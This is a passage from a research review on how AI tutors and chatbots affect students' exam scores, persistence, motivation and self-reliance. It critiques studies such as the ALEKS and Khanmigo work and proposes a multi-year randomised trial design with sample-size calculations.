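Many of the earliest start dates may be wrong. The estimates for early 2023 rely on pupils who said they had started in September or October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. AI systems were weaker then, and pupils in mainland China needed a VPN to get around internet blocks and reach OpenAI's models. Yet the estimated loss after five months of use was larger for these pupils than for those who started in early 2025 with much better tools. Another possible explanation for this difference is that the later pupils used AI more wisely.

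#### Other shocks

Something else could have both led pupils to use AI and lowered their scores. Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Their children often do worse at school, and might turn to a chatbot because nobody is at home to help.

Strömberg and colleagues looked for similar falls among pupils who weren't using AI and found only five whose scores had dropped by 20% within six months. Few pupils used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if shocks such as family troubles often caused falls that large, many more non-users should have had them. This is a strong argument that shocks don't explain the whole loss, though smaller ones could still account for part of it. Demombynes thinks the true effect may be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

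Henkel also points out that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. If teachers had written easier or harder exams for classes with many AI users, the monthly results could be misleading. But the loss was about 23% on county-wide exams, where pupils in different schools answered the same questions, so the teachers' own exams can't be the main explanation.

#### Weaker evidence from the entrance exams

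The entrance exam scores are less open to doubts about marking, because outside experts write the exams and two people mark each answer. But the causal evidence is weaker. Pupils don't take the same entrance exam every month, so the researchers had to use a monthly exam as the "before" score. They also couldn't check whether the entrance exam scores of future users and non-users had been moving in parallel.

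Two checks offer some reassurance about the estimated loss. Twelfth-graders who later used AI had scored almost exactly the same on the high-school entrance exam in June 2022 as those who did not. A simpler analysis, which adjusts for earlier scores and family background, estimates an average loss of about 5% on both entrance exams, compared with 7% from difference-in-differences.

The losses of 24% and 18% are less certain. They come from pupils who had started by June 2023, when AI use was still rare and Doubao, one of the most popular tools by 2025, had not yet launched. High scorers tended to start earlier, and they also lost more. The losses among these early starters may therefore not predict what will happen to the many pupils who started in 2025.

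Performance on the high-school entrance exam fell by an estimated 24% among students who had used AI for at least two years. For the average user, the fall was about 7%, and since about a fifth of students never used AI, the fall across all students was between 5 and 6%. Some coverage applies the 24% to all students, including *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026), which reports it as a fall in "overall student performance".

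AI use probably lowered exam scores in this county. Scores began to fall when pupils say they started using it, fell further with more reported use, and fell on exams that their teachers didn't write. The size of the loss is much less certain. Even if the larger figures are wrong, an average loss of 5 to 7% on the entrance exams is 0.3 to 0.5 SD, which would be a serious harm.

### Problems that are easy or hard to paste into a chatbot

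Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an adaptive maths platform with more than four million students a year, rather than asking students about AI. They compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. McGraw Hill owns ALEKS and employs four of the paper's five authors.

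The researchers first looked at study time, using 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on word problems but not on graph problems. Over eleven quarters, time on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. It did not change detectably in grade 5, where children have less freedom to use AI. The records show that students finished faster, but they do not show whether students learned less.

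The evidence on learning comes from a far smaller dataset. More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in maths courses. Students usually take it first without supervision, practise on the platform and then take it again. The software adapts most questions to the student's earlier answers, but chooses about one in 30 at random. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 6,698 answers to these random questions from supervised tests, where students could not use AI.

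By late 2025, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a student who gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1. Reducing those odds by 25% gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* equates the 25% with a drop from 80% to 60% right, but that drop would cut the odds by more than 60%.

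The confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds, so a student at 80% might have dropped to 69% or hardly dropped at all. The researchers also checked the result by randomly shuffling the labels "word" and "graph" 1,000 times. One version of this check gave a p-value of 0.056, and another, which shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty, gave 0.027. The result is suggestive, but much less secure than readers would expect from a sample of 3.2 million.

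### What the ALEKS comparison rules out

Pandemic school closures, weaker students and changes to the platform should have affected graph problems as well as word problems, so they can't easily explain why only word problems changed. ALEKS added no AI help of its own during this period.

The time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by about 12% in unsupervised tests but did not change in supervised ones. This suggests that students had not simply become quicker at word problems.

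The researchers also analysed random questions from unsupervised tests, and found that the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% relative to graph problems. They argue that only AI use could produce a rise in unsupervised tests and a fall in supervised ones. The rise is strong evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the fall in supervised ones.

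If students' reading had got worse for some other reason, that could produce the same rise and fall. Students would find word problems harder in both settings, but in unsupervised tests a chatbot could hide the weakness by supplying the answers. For this explanation to hold, reading must have worsened at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and Rismanchian and colleagues found no earlier downward trend. But their data on random questions begin in mid-2020, only a little over two years before ChatGPT, and much of that period fell during the pandemic.

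AI could also have harmed students who didn't use it to study. If a student uses a chatbot on the first, unsupervised test, ALEKS will overestimate what they know and may give them less practice on word problems, so they do worse on the supervised test. Rismanchian and colleagues mention that AI can distort the software's estimates in this way, but their data can't separate this effect from that of students offloading work to AI during practice.

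The gap grew over eleven quarters, but this doesn't show delayed harm. Different students took the tests each quarter, so the gap could have widened simply because more of them used AI. The researchers did not link individual students' study records to their later test results, and the records of study time come from a different group of students. The researchers therefore can't tell how long any student's loss lasted, or whether an ordinary term of college maths would repair it.

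The method will also become harder to use. Rismanchian and colleagues expect graph problems to become easier to hand over to AI that can read images and operate a browser. If students then learn less from both kinds of problem, the difference between the two will understate the harm.

ALEKS is older tutoring software, and many students apparently used a chatbot to get around it. Pupils could do the same to an AI tutor that refuses to give answers. A trial that records only what they do inside the tutor would count the chatbot's correct answers as theirs.

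## Measuring motivation, persistence and self-reliance

In the invented two-skill model, a tutor's long-run effect depended mostly on how well pupils could study alone, which the posttest did not measure. Researchers can measure self-reliance or motivation by asking learners about themselves, watching what they do on a task, or looking up what they later choose to do.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and later choices

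Questionnaires are cheap and are the most direct way to find out whether learners enjoy a subject or feel confident in it. But the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that students who depended more on AI were less confident in their academic abilities, with a correlation of −0.46. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) found a correlation of +0.64 between dependence and confidence among American undergraduates. But the American students were rating how well they could write with AI's help. A tutor could raise that kind of confidence while lowering learners' confidence in working alone.

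Measures of behaviour on a task, such as how often learners skip problems or how long they spend on them, don't rely on learners' opinions of themselves, but they can be ambiguous. A pupil who skips a problem may not care about it or may not know how to start, and a pupil who spends ten minutes on it may be determined or just confused.

Records of later choices, such as taking an optional maths course, asking a teacher for help or studying in the holidays, are closest to what parents and schools care about. These records take years to collect, and the choices depend on what a school offers. If a school moves tutored pupils into a higher maths set, more of them may choose advanced maths later even if their interest in the subject hasn't grown.

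Averages from voluntary study can also rise without any student becoming more motivated, if the less keen students stop studying. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) reports that an AI tutoring platform's main performance measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas. Teachers require students to use the platform in term time, so its developers think that mainly the keener students carried on during the holidays.

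### Giving up after ten minutes of AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that measured behaviour in 1,222 adults. Participants worked through a series of problems online. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The control group had no AI. After about ten minutes, the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve unaided. They could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

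| Experiment | Task | People analysed | Correct without AI: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2 | Fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In the three experiments, the AI group performed worse without assistance, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 SD. It also skipped more, by 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42 SD, though the 0.10 SD difference is not statistically significant.

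The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. The exclusions removed about 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group, so the AI group kept more weak participants. The second experiment fixed this problem by giving everyone a short pretest without AI. Its effect on performance was less than half as large. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that people did worse without the AI, but mixed on whether they gave up more.

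Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability. That seems too strong, because people are more likely to skip problems they find hard. The control group had just practised on about a dozen problems, and the AI group had often practised on fewer. In the first experiment, the AI group also got only about 71% of the problems they attempted right, against 83% for the control group. Some of the AI group's extra skipping may therefore have come from missed practice rather than weaker motivation.

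In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. As at Middlebury, though, participants chose how to use the AI. Another 37 people said they hadn't used it, and they got 89% of the final problems right, 12 percentage points more than the control group. Not using the AI wouldn't have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, even though the groups had similar pretest scores.

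All three experiments measured an immediate reaction rather than a lasting trait. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel slow. That feeling might pass after an hour of ordinary work, or it might build up with daily AI use. To find out, researchers would have to retest the same people a day, a week and several months later.

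### Motivation can fall while scores stay the same

A school trial in Turkey found a loss of motivation among students over a longer period. Their teachers had an AI assistant for preparing lessons, but AI did not tutor the students, and nobody told them about the assistant.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned 193 teachers in 14 private schools either to get this assistant or to carry on as usual. The trial covered 2,816 students and ran for ten weeks in spring 2025. Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 SD lower, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 46th percentile. Average exam scores did not change detectably.

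That average hides a difference between teachers. Kirschner's essay on the trial, *Efficient ≠ Good*, reports that exam scores fell by 0.13 SD and confidence by 0.18 SD among students of the lower-performing teachers. Kirschner also points out that the exams had ceiling effects, meaning that many students scored close to full marks. Such exams can miss both gains and losses among the strongest students.

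It is unclear why motivation fell. Half of the teachers' conversations with the assistant contained no more than two prompts, so teachers may have used generic material with little editing. But the researchers did not observe any lessons, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Control teachers could use other AI tools, so the trial compared this assistant with whatever those teachers chose to use.

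The trial is weak evidence about AI tutors, but it shows why an evaluation should measure motivation separately. Average exam scores alone would have suggested that the assistant made no difference. The trial can't show whether the loss of motivation lasted. In older programmes, effects on social and emotional skills often faded within a year. A later follow-up would be hard to interpret, because students rated about five courses each and many probably had teachers from both groups.

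### Enjoying a tool and learning from it

Learners can also rate a tool more highly without learning more from it. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Henze and colleagues in which 50 student teachers in Germany analysed physics data with either a chatbot or Excel. The chatbot group enjoyed the work more and thought the method was more effective, but did not learn detectably more. In two other experiments, students found AI feedback clearer or more motivating than feedback from teachers, but learned about the same amount from both.

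Small studies like the German one can't show that learning was equal. With 25 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 SD or more, which is far larger than most tutoring effects.

Experiments in which ratings and scores move in opposite directions are more informative. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, students whose chatbot began with hints felt more encouraged and independent than those who got answers straight away, but they learned less. A developer who chose between the two versions by asking students how independent they felt would have picked the one that taught them less. The English pupils who preferred a chatbot to taking notes made a similar mistake, because they remembered less with the chatbot.

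One reason may be offloading, since people often enjoy a tool that makes work easier. But enjoyment and learning can go together. The high-school students who used Learn Your Way learned more from it than from a digital textbook, and they liked it more.

Ratings are still useful for predicting whether pupils will use a tutor voluntarily. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes trials with 355 American pupils in grades 1 to 5, who used an AI literacy tutor alone or with a human tutor's support. It suggests that getting pupils to use such tools may be much harder than schools assume.

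### When the novelty wears off

A novelty effect is a temporary rise in interest or effort that occurs because a tool is new. Unlike fadeout, it shrinks while learners still have the tool.

*Stimulating and sustaining interest in a language course* (Fryer, Ainley and colleagues, 2017) followed 122 university students learning English in Japan for 12 weeks. The students did a series of speaking tasks, each with both a human partner and a chatbot. They found the two about equally interesting at first, but by the second task their interest in the chatbot had dropped, while their interest in the human partner had not. Only interest in the human partner predicted later interest in the course. The chatbot was Cleverbot, which is much less capable than today's language models, so students may have lost interest because its conversation was poor.

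In the invented example below, pupils rate their interest in maths sessions on a seven-point scale. On the first day, pupils with either tutor average 1.2 points above the control group. Tutor P's lead comes entirely from novelty and halves every two weeks. Tutor Q's lead is made up of 0.8 points from novelty, which fade at the same rate, and 0.4 points that last.

| Lead over the control group (points) | First day | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 16 |
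|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor P | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Tutor Q | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

After two surveys, researchers would know only that interest was falling for both tutors. A third survey shows that the fall is slowing. Tutor Q's lead drops by 0.40 and then by 0.20. If each drop is half the one before, the remaining drops will add up to another 0.20, leaving a lasting lead of 0.40. Tutor P's lead drops by 0.60 and then by 0.30, so under the same assumption it will lose another 0.30 and reach zero. Real answers are too noisy to project this precisely, so researchers should also survey pupils late in the year. They also need to survey the control group at the same times, because interest may fall in any class during the year.

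Many studies end too early to show whether learners stay interested in an AI tutor. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports the Taiwanese trial of adaptive problem order, notes that 31 of the 44 studies of learning in one meta-analysis lasted eight weeks or less. The Taiwanese trial lasted five months, and its researchers think greater engagement helped produce the gain. But both groups had an AI tutor, so comparing them can't show whether interest in the tutor lasted.

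Some evidence suggests that motivation doesn't always disappear with the novelty. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), people who exercised with AI-generated videos got an early boost that weakened over four weeks, but they still did better than the control group. A meta-analysis of 71 studies, which Wang summarises in *AI Boosts Motivation with Guidance, Steady Use and Self-Efficacy*, found that generative AI tools had moderate positive effects on motivation and engagement. The effects were larger with steady use than in one-off trials, which is the opposite of what novelty alone would produce. However, studies of steady use may differ from one-off trials in other ways, such as how much teachers helped.

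Students also change how they use a tutor as they become familiar with it. The developers who saw the holiday improvement found that whenever they made their tutor better at withholding answers, students soon learned new ways to get answers out of it, which undid some of the gain. A tutor may therefore be less effective at preventing offloading in its sixth month than in its first.

### Questionnaires about dependence on AI

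Several research groups have developed questionnaires to measure dependence on AI. Wu and colleagues' scale has 22 statements about emotional dependence, reliance on AI to complete tasks, reliance on it for thinking, and loss of control. Students rate statements such as "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" from 1 to 5. The researchers tested the scale on two samples of 400 Chinese undergraduates, and the answers fell into the four expected groups.

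That is evidence that the statements belong together, but it doesn't show that students with high scores have lost any ability. Students who use AI well could also agree with the statement that using it makes them feel calm and relaxed. For another statement, students have to judge whether their ability to solve problems independently has declined, and students are often poor judges of their own learning. Wu and colleagues also classify an average of 3.5 or more as high dependence. The mean across both samples was 3.94 with an SD of 0.39, so nearly nine in ten students would count as highly dependent.

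Students may also be unwilling to admit to dependence. Hossain and Nawmi developed a 20-item scale with 382 undergraduates and interviewed 14 of them. Seven said they had handed whole writing tasks to AI in the past, but nobody said they still did. They may have changed their habits, or they may have been too embarrassed to say they hadn't. One student used AI less because of an accusation of cheating, but a researcher using the scale could mistake this for a deliberate approach to learning.

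These scales are a poor choice as the main outcome of a trial. Pupils who have never used AI can't feel uneasy without it, so a treated group could score higher just because it knows the tool. There is also no good evidence yet on how dependence develops. Wu and colleagues found higher scores among students in later years of university, but they compared different students rather than following the same ones. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning* was also a one-off survey, which gave 1,869 Chinese students an 11-item scale, and so was *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, which used nine of Wu and colleagues' items. No study using these scales appears to have followed students beyond one term.

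Longer follow-ups are feasible. In *Chatbot learning partners*, a second study of student interest in the Japanese course, Fryer, Nakao and Thompson repeated the conversations after a 20-week gap with 91 of the original 122 students.

### Measuring self-reliance over several years

Tests of self-reliance should make sense both for pupils who have used an AI tutor and for those who haven't. The most direct test is to have both groups learn an unfamiliar topic, such as clock arithmetic (in which 9 + 5 = 2), without AI. Pupils would take a short pretest, study a text with worked examples for 40 minutes and then take a test. Researchers would repeat this every year with a different topic. The topic should depend as little as possible on what the tutor taught. Otherwise, tutored pupils may learn it faster because they know more maths, not because they study better.

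Another test of self-reliance is to let pupils choose whether to use help, then measure how often they ask for it on problems they could have solved alone. Pupils who are stuck should ask, so never asking isn't a sign of self-reliance. Researchers can estimate which problems pupils could have solved alone by removing the help button from a random selection and seeing which kinds they solve without it. In the invented example below, each group can solve half of the problems alone.

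| Share of problems on which pupils ask for help | Problems they could solve alone | Problems they could not | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Pupils of tutor R | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Pupils of tutor S | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Pupils taught by Tutor R and Tutor S both ask for help more than the control group does. Tutor R's pupils have become more dependent, because all their extra requests are for help they don't need. Tutor S's pupils have become better at asking when they are stuck. A count of requests, such as the usage records from the Khanmigo trial, can't distinguish greater dependence from better help-seeking.

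Researchers can also test whether pupils are willing to attempt hard problems. Liu and colleagues gave everyone the same problems, which made it difficult to separate persistence from ability. A fairer test would give each pupil problems they had about a one-in-three chance of solving, and record whether they started, how many approaches they tried and how long they worked before giving up. If tutored pupils gave up sooner on the last day of the programme but not a week later, the effect was a passing reaction. If they still gave up sooner after a summer without AI, it would look more like a habit.

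These tests are themselves surrogate outcomes, so researchers should check whether they predict later choices. If pupils who do well on them are no more likely than other pupils to take optional courses or study voluntarily two years later, the tests may measure little that matters outside the test.

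## How to evaluate an AI tutor over several years

A test of how well learners study on their own can reveal delayed harm only if researchers give it to two comparable groups long after the tutoring ends. Few trials of AI tutors keep their groups comparable for that long, so researchers have to design the trial around the later tests from the start.

The design below is for a maths tutor that pupils use throughout sixth grade, at age 11 or 12. It measures how the tutor changes what pupils know, and how well they learn without AI, up to three years after they last used the tutor. Most American sixth-graders will still be at the same school a year after the programme ends, and nearly all will still be in school for the three-year test at the end of ninth grade.

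### Whom to randomise, and against what

Researchers should randomise individual pupils, so that each pupil stays in the same group for as long as researchers can track them. The Khanmigo trial randomised grades, and many pupils changed groups when they moved up a year. Software makes individual assignment easy because each pupil's account can open a different version. Eedi's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes a British trial that does this, with 1,200 pupils who each stay in one group throughout.

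The drawback is that pupils from different groups sit in the same classroom. A control pupil may read the tutor's explanations on a neighbour's screen, and a teacher may spend more time with the pupils who have no tutor. Either would make the tutor look less useful than it is, so observers should record how teachers divide their time. Randomising whole classes would reduce both problems but require several times as many pupils.

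| Group | Pupils | What a comparison with the one-year tutor group shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor for one year | 3,600 | – |
| Usual maths lessons | 3,600 | Whether the whole package helps |
| The same software without AI | 3,600 | What the AI adds to the exercises and videos |
| Human tutor for one year | 800 | Whether gains from a person are larger or last longer |
| AI tutor for two years | 1,000 | What a second year adds |

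A school deciding whether to buy the tutor needs the comparison with usual lessons, while a developer needs the comparison with the same software. Oreopoulos and colleagues made the second comparison with NUMI over a single week. All groups should spend equal time on maths, because otherwise a gain may come only from extra practice.

The human-tutor group is small because human tutoring is expensive. Oreopoulos and Low put the licence for Khan Academy with Khanmigo at about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, tutoring 800 pupils would cost $2.4 million, compared with $54,000 for 3,600 pupils' licences. A group of 800 is still large enough to detect a gap of about 0.08 SD between human and AI tutoring at posttest.

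### Three tasks on four dates

On each date, every group does the same three tasks:

1. An unassisted test of the material the tutor taught. Some questions stay the same each time, which lets researchers put all the scores on one scale and separate forgetting from catch-up.
2. A new unit that pupils study without AI and then take a test on. This measures self-reliance.
3. A longer problem with AI allowed, such as planning a school trip from a page of prices and timetables. Everyone uses the same chatbot.

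The third task lets pupils use a chatbot because they will have AI for much of their later work. A tutor might make them better at working with AI and worse at working without it, and schools would want to know both. But scores on this task also depend on the chatbot, which will be more capable in three years. Researchers can compare the groups on any one date, but if the gap between the groups changes from one date to another, the new chatbot may be the reason.

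The AI task should come last, preferably on a different day, because adults in experiments by Liu and colleagues did worse on unaided problems right after ten minutes of AI help.

| Time since last use of the tutor | Month | What this date adds |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | June, grade 6 | The size of the first effect, and early signs of offloading |
| 3 months | September, grade 7 | Forgetting over a summer without lessons |
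| 1 year | June, grade 7 | Catch-up during ordinary lessons |
| 3 years | June, grade 9 | Delayed harm or benefit, and course choices |

The September test is useful because neither group has had maths lessons since June. If the lead has already shrunk by then, forgetting is the likely cause. If it shrinks only during seventh grade, catch-up is more likely.

The September test might refresh what the tutored pupils learned and slow the fadeout that researchers want to measure. To check, they could have a random third of each group skip that test, then see whether those pupils score differently from the rest of their group the following June.

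### How many pupils the trial needs

For two groups of equal size and pupils randomised individually, the usual formula is:

pupils per group = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the effect is real.

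For an effect of 0.14 SD, the most favourable estimate for a year with Khanmigo, the formula gives 15.7/0.0196, or about 800 pupils per group. If 40% of the effect remains a year later, as in the preschool maths trials, the effect falls to 0.056 SD and the trial needs about 5,000 pupils per group. With 800 per group, it would have about a 20% chance of detecting the remaining effect, and its researchers might well report that the effect had disappeared.

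Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores reduces the number of pupils a trial needs, by half if those scores explain half of the variation in later scores. The adjustment helped even more in the Khanmigo trial, where it cut the standard error from 0.046 to 0.019 SD. Reaching the same precision with a larger sample would have taken almost six times as many classes and schools. But the earlier scores in that trial were only a few months old, and scores from three years earlier will explain less of the variation.

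Randomising whole classes has the opposite effect. Classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble one another, so 25 pupils from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. The required number of pupils is multiplied by:

1 + (class size − 1) × share of score variation that lies between classes

With classes of 25 and an assumed share of 0.15, this is 1 + 24 × 0.15, or 4.6.

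| Pupils needed per group | To detect 0.14 SD | To detect 0.056 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pupils, no earlier scores | 800 | 5,000 |
| Individual pupils, earlier scores explain half | 400 | 2,500 |
| Whole classes, no earlier scores | 3,700 | 23,000 |
| Whole classes, earlier scores explain half | 1,850 | 11,500 |

The three main groups therefore need about 2,500 pupils each at the last test. If 30% have dropped out by then, the researchers must recruit about 3,600 per group.

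Even this trial would miss some plausible effects. If the lead kept shrinking to 40% of its size every year, it would be 0.009 SD after three years, and detecting it would take almost 100,000 pupils per group, even after adjusting for earlier scores. A three-year result near zero would still be useful because its margin of error would be about 0.04 SD, small enough to rule out a loss like the 0.10 SD that tutor D's pupils suffered.

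### When the control group starts using AI

Researchers can't keep a control group from using AI for four years, even if they can withhold the tutor being studied. Suppose that anyone who uses an AI tutor gains 0.14 SD and never loses it. By the posttest, 90% of the treated group have used one, and so have 20% of the control group, who found something similar at home. A year later, the control group's share has risen to 70%.

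| | Treated pupils who have used AI | Control pupils who have used AI | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posttest | 90% | 20% | 0.14 × 0.70 = 0.098 SD |
| One year later | 90% | 70% | 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.028 SD |

The apparent persistence rate is 29% because the control group has also used a tutor. No pupil has lost anything, and using a tutor helps as much as before. The rate is almost exactly the share of older programmes' effects that remained after one to two years.

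Chatbots can also create a false sleeper effect. For example, a tutor might teach nothing lasting, while an open chatbot lowers its users' scores by 0.10 SD. If 70% of control pupils take up the chatbot but only 20% of tutored pupils do, the control group loses 0.07 SD and the tutored group loses 0.02 SD, which puts the tutored pupils 0.05 SD ahead. They benefit only because having the tutor made them less likely to use the chatbot, so the benefit would disappear in a school that found another way to keep pupils from using it.

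Dividing the measured effect by the difference in use gives the right answer in the first example (0.028/0.20 = 0.14). But it also multiplies the margin of error by five, and it assumes that the control group's AI works as well as the tutor. That assumption is hard to make after the Turkish experiment, in which an open chatbot did harm and a guarded one didn't.

Researchers should measure AI use directly. On every test date, they should ask both groups the same questions about which AI tools they use and how, and check the answers against app records where families agree. Bailey and colleagues complain that reports on educational programmes often describe the treatment carefully but include much less about what the control group experienced.

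Which figure matters depends on the decision. A school whose pupils already use AI tutors at home would gain about 0.028 SD by providing one. A government comparing AI tutoring with no AI tutoring should use the 0.14 SD figure.

### Waiting lists and missing pupils

Schools often agree to a trial only if the control group gets the tutor later, but a waiting list ends the long-run comparison on the day the control group starts. For example, researchers could instead offer schools free licences for future sixth-graders who aren't in the trial. They could also give control pupils an AI tutor in another subject, but pupils who get used to offloading work to a tutor in science might do the same in maths, and the trial would then have no group without that habit.

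Repeated randomisation causes a similar problem. J-PAL's *NUMI* describes a planned evaluation in Tennessee with 1,500 to 2,100 pupils, who will be randomly reassigned each trimester to software with or without AI. This design is efficient for comparing short-run effects, but after three trimesters only about one pupil in eight will have had the AI every time, and about as many will never have had it. A later comparison of those two groups would involve roughly 190 to 260 pupils in each.

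Pupils who leave before the final test can bias the results even when most stay. Suppose researchers test 80% of the tutored group and 75% of the control group after three years. The extra tutored pupils may be struggling pupils whom the tutor kept in school, or strong ones who would otherwise have moved away. To bound the bias, researchers can remove the surplus from the tutored group, first from the highest scorers and then from the lowest. The surplus is 5 of every 80 pupils tested, or about 6%. Removing that many from one end of a normal distribution moves the average by 0.13 SD, so an effect of 0.056 SD would have bounds of about −0.08 and 0.19 SD.

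These bounds assume that the tutor affects dropout in only one direction. Even so, a five-point difference in dropout makes a small effect uninterpretable. A one-point difference would move the average by only 0.03 SD.

Using school records is the cheapest way to lose track of fewer pupils. In the Khanmigo trial, the district tested pupils in every group three times a year, and Oreopoulos and Low found no sign that missing scores depended on the programme. Over the two years, though, 482 eighth-graders left for high school and another 190 pupils left for other reasons. A three-year follow-up therefore needs families' permission at the start to use records from later schools, and an agreement with the state as well as the district. Researchers will still need to visit at least a random sample of pupils, because the records can show test scores, absences and whether pupils take algebra early,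 but not how well they learn a new topic alone.

### Taking the tutor away, and bringing lessons back

A long trial can separate new gains from old ones only if some pupils stop using the tutor while others keep it for a second year. At the start, researchers should randomly choose the 1,000 pupils who will keep it, but tell nobody which ones they are until the first year ends, so that knowing doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

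Suppose both tutored groups lead the control group by 0.14 SD after the first year. After the second year, pupils who stopped tutoring are 0.06 SD ahead of the control group and those who continued are 0.20 SD ahead. Of that 0.20 SD, 0.06 probably remains from the first year and 0.14 comes from the second.

Refresher lessons can test whether pupils retain any of a skill that seems to have faded. After the one-year test, researchers could give a random half of each group two weeks of revision. If the revision helps the tutored pupils more than the control pupils, the tutored pupils had kept some knowledge that the test didn't detect. But finding a difference between two effects takes about four times as many pupils as finding one effect of the same size, so this trial could only detect a difference of about 0.10 SD or more. Also, only the half who get no revision can show what happens when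 lessons stop for good.

### When the tutor changes during the trial

A company may replace its tutor's underlying model several times in one school year. The simplest solution is for researchers to buy a fixed version and use it all year. If the company won't agree to this, they should record the date of every change, save the tutor's instructions and test each version with the same set of pupil questions. They can then describe what pupils used, but they can't tell which version produced the effect.

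Online companies also struggle to evaluate products that change during a long experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, mostly from companies such as Netflix, Meta and Pinterest, discussed how to judge long-run effects. According to the paper, a long experiment on a changing product measures the effect of a sequence of versions, and separating the effects of those versions is an unsolved problem. One partial solution is to run short experiments alongside the long one. For example, if a new model arrives in January, half of the tutored pupils could get it at once and the other half in March, which would give two months of fair comparison.

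### Writing down the predictions first

Three tasks on four dates give 12 results for each pair of groups, enough for one to look significant by chance. Researchers should therefore publicly register one main outcome before the trial begins. The best choice here is the unassisted test of taught material after one year, because older trials provide comparison figures.

Evaluators can also register predictions. Watts and colleagues conclude that evaluators can use the posttest effect to forecast the later one. For a posttest effect of 0.14 SD, the line from the preschool maths trials predicts 0.06 SD after a year, while the line from the wider set of programmes predicts 0.12 SD. The standard error at one year would be about 0.02 SD, so this trial could show which forecast was closer.

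Anyone who expects delayed harm should predict where it will appear first. If offloading is the cause, tutored pupils should do worse than the control group on the new unit in June of sixth grade, while still ahead on the taught material. If they fall behind three years later without that early sign, the cause is probably something else.

### Predicting the long run from early results

Schools will choose tutors before any three-year results arrive, so they need early measures that predict later results. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one forecast of the long-term outcome. The method needs both a trial with only early results and older records that follow other pupils from the same early measures to the long-term outcome.

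In an invented example, the outcome is graduation from high school and the early measures are maths and reading scores.

1. In the older records, pupils who score 1 SD higher in maths are 6 percentage points more likely to graduate, and those who score 1 SD higher in reading are 4 points more likely, with the other score held constant.
2. In the trial, the tutor raises maths by 0.14 SD and reading by 0.02 SD.
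3. The predicted effect on graduation is 0.14 × 6 + 0.02 × 4, or about 0.9 percentage points.

This method works only if three conditions hold. The pupils with and without the tutor must be comparable, which randomisation ensures. Early scores must predict graduation in the same way for the trial's pupils as for those in the older records. And among pupils with the same early scores, those who had the tutor must be as likely to graduate as those who didn't. This last condition, called surrogacy, fails if the tutor also affects graduation in ways that the scores don't capture. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller classes, which may raise earnings through non-cognitive skills that standardised tests miss.

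For AI tutors, the obvious missing route is independent study. Suppose the older records had included a test of it, and that with all three measures in the formula, 1 SD was worth 5 points for maths, 3 for reading and 10 for independent study. If the tutor lowered independent study by 0.10 SD, the forecast would be 0.70 + 0.06 − 1.00, a fall of about 0.2 points instead of the gain predicted without that measure. But schools have rarely tested independent study, so few older records could be used to estimate the 10-point figure.

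#### How well the forecasts work

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They needed only the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records to predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years. That is encouraging, but early employment is much more closely related to later employment than a sixth-grade maths score is to graduation.

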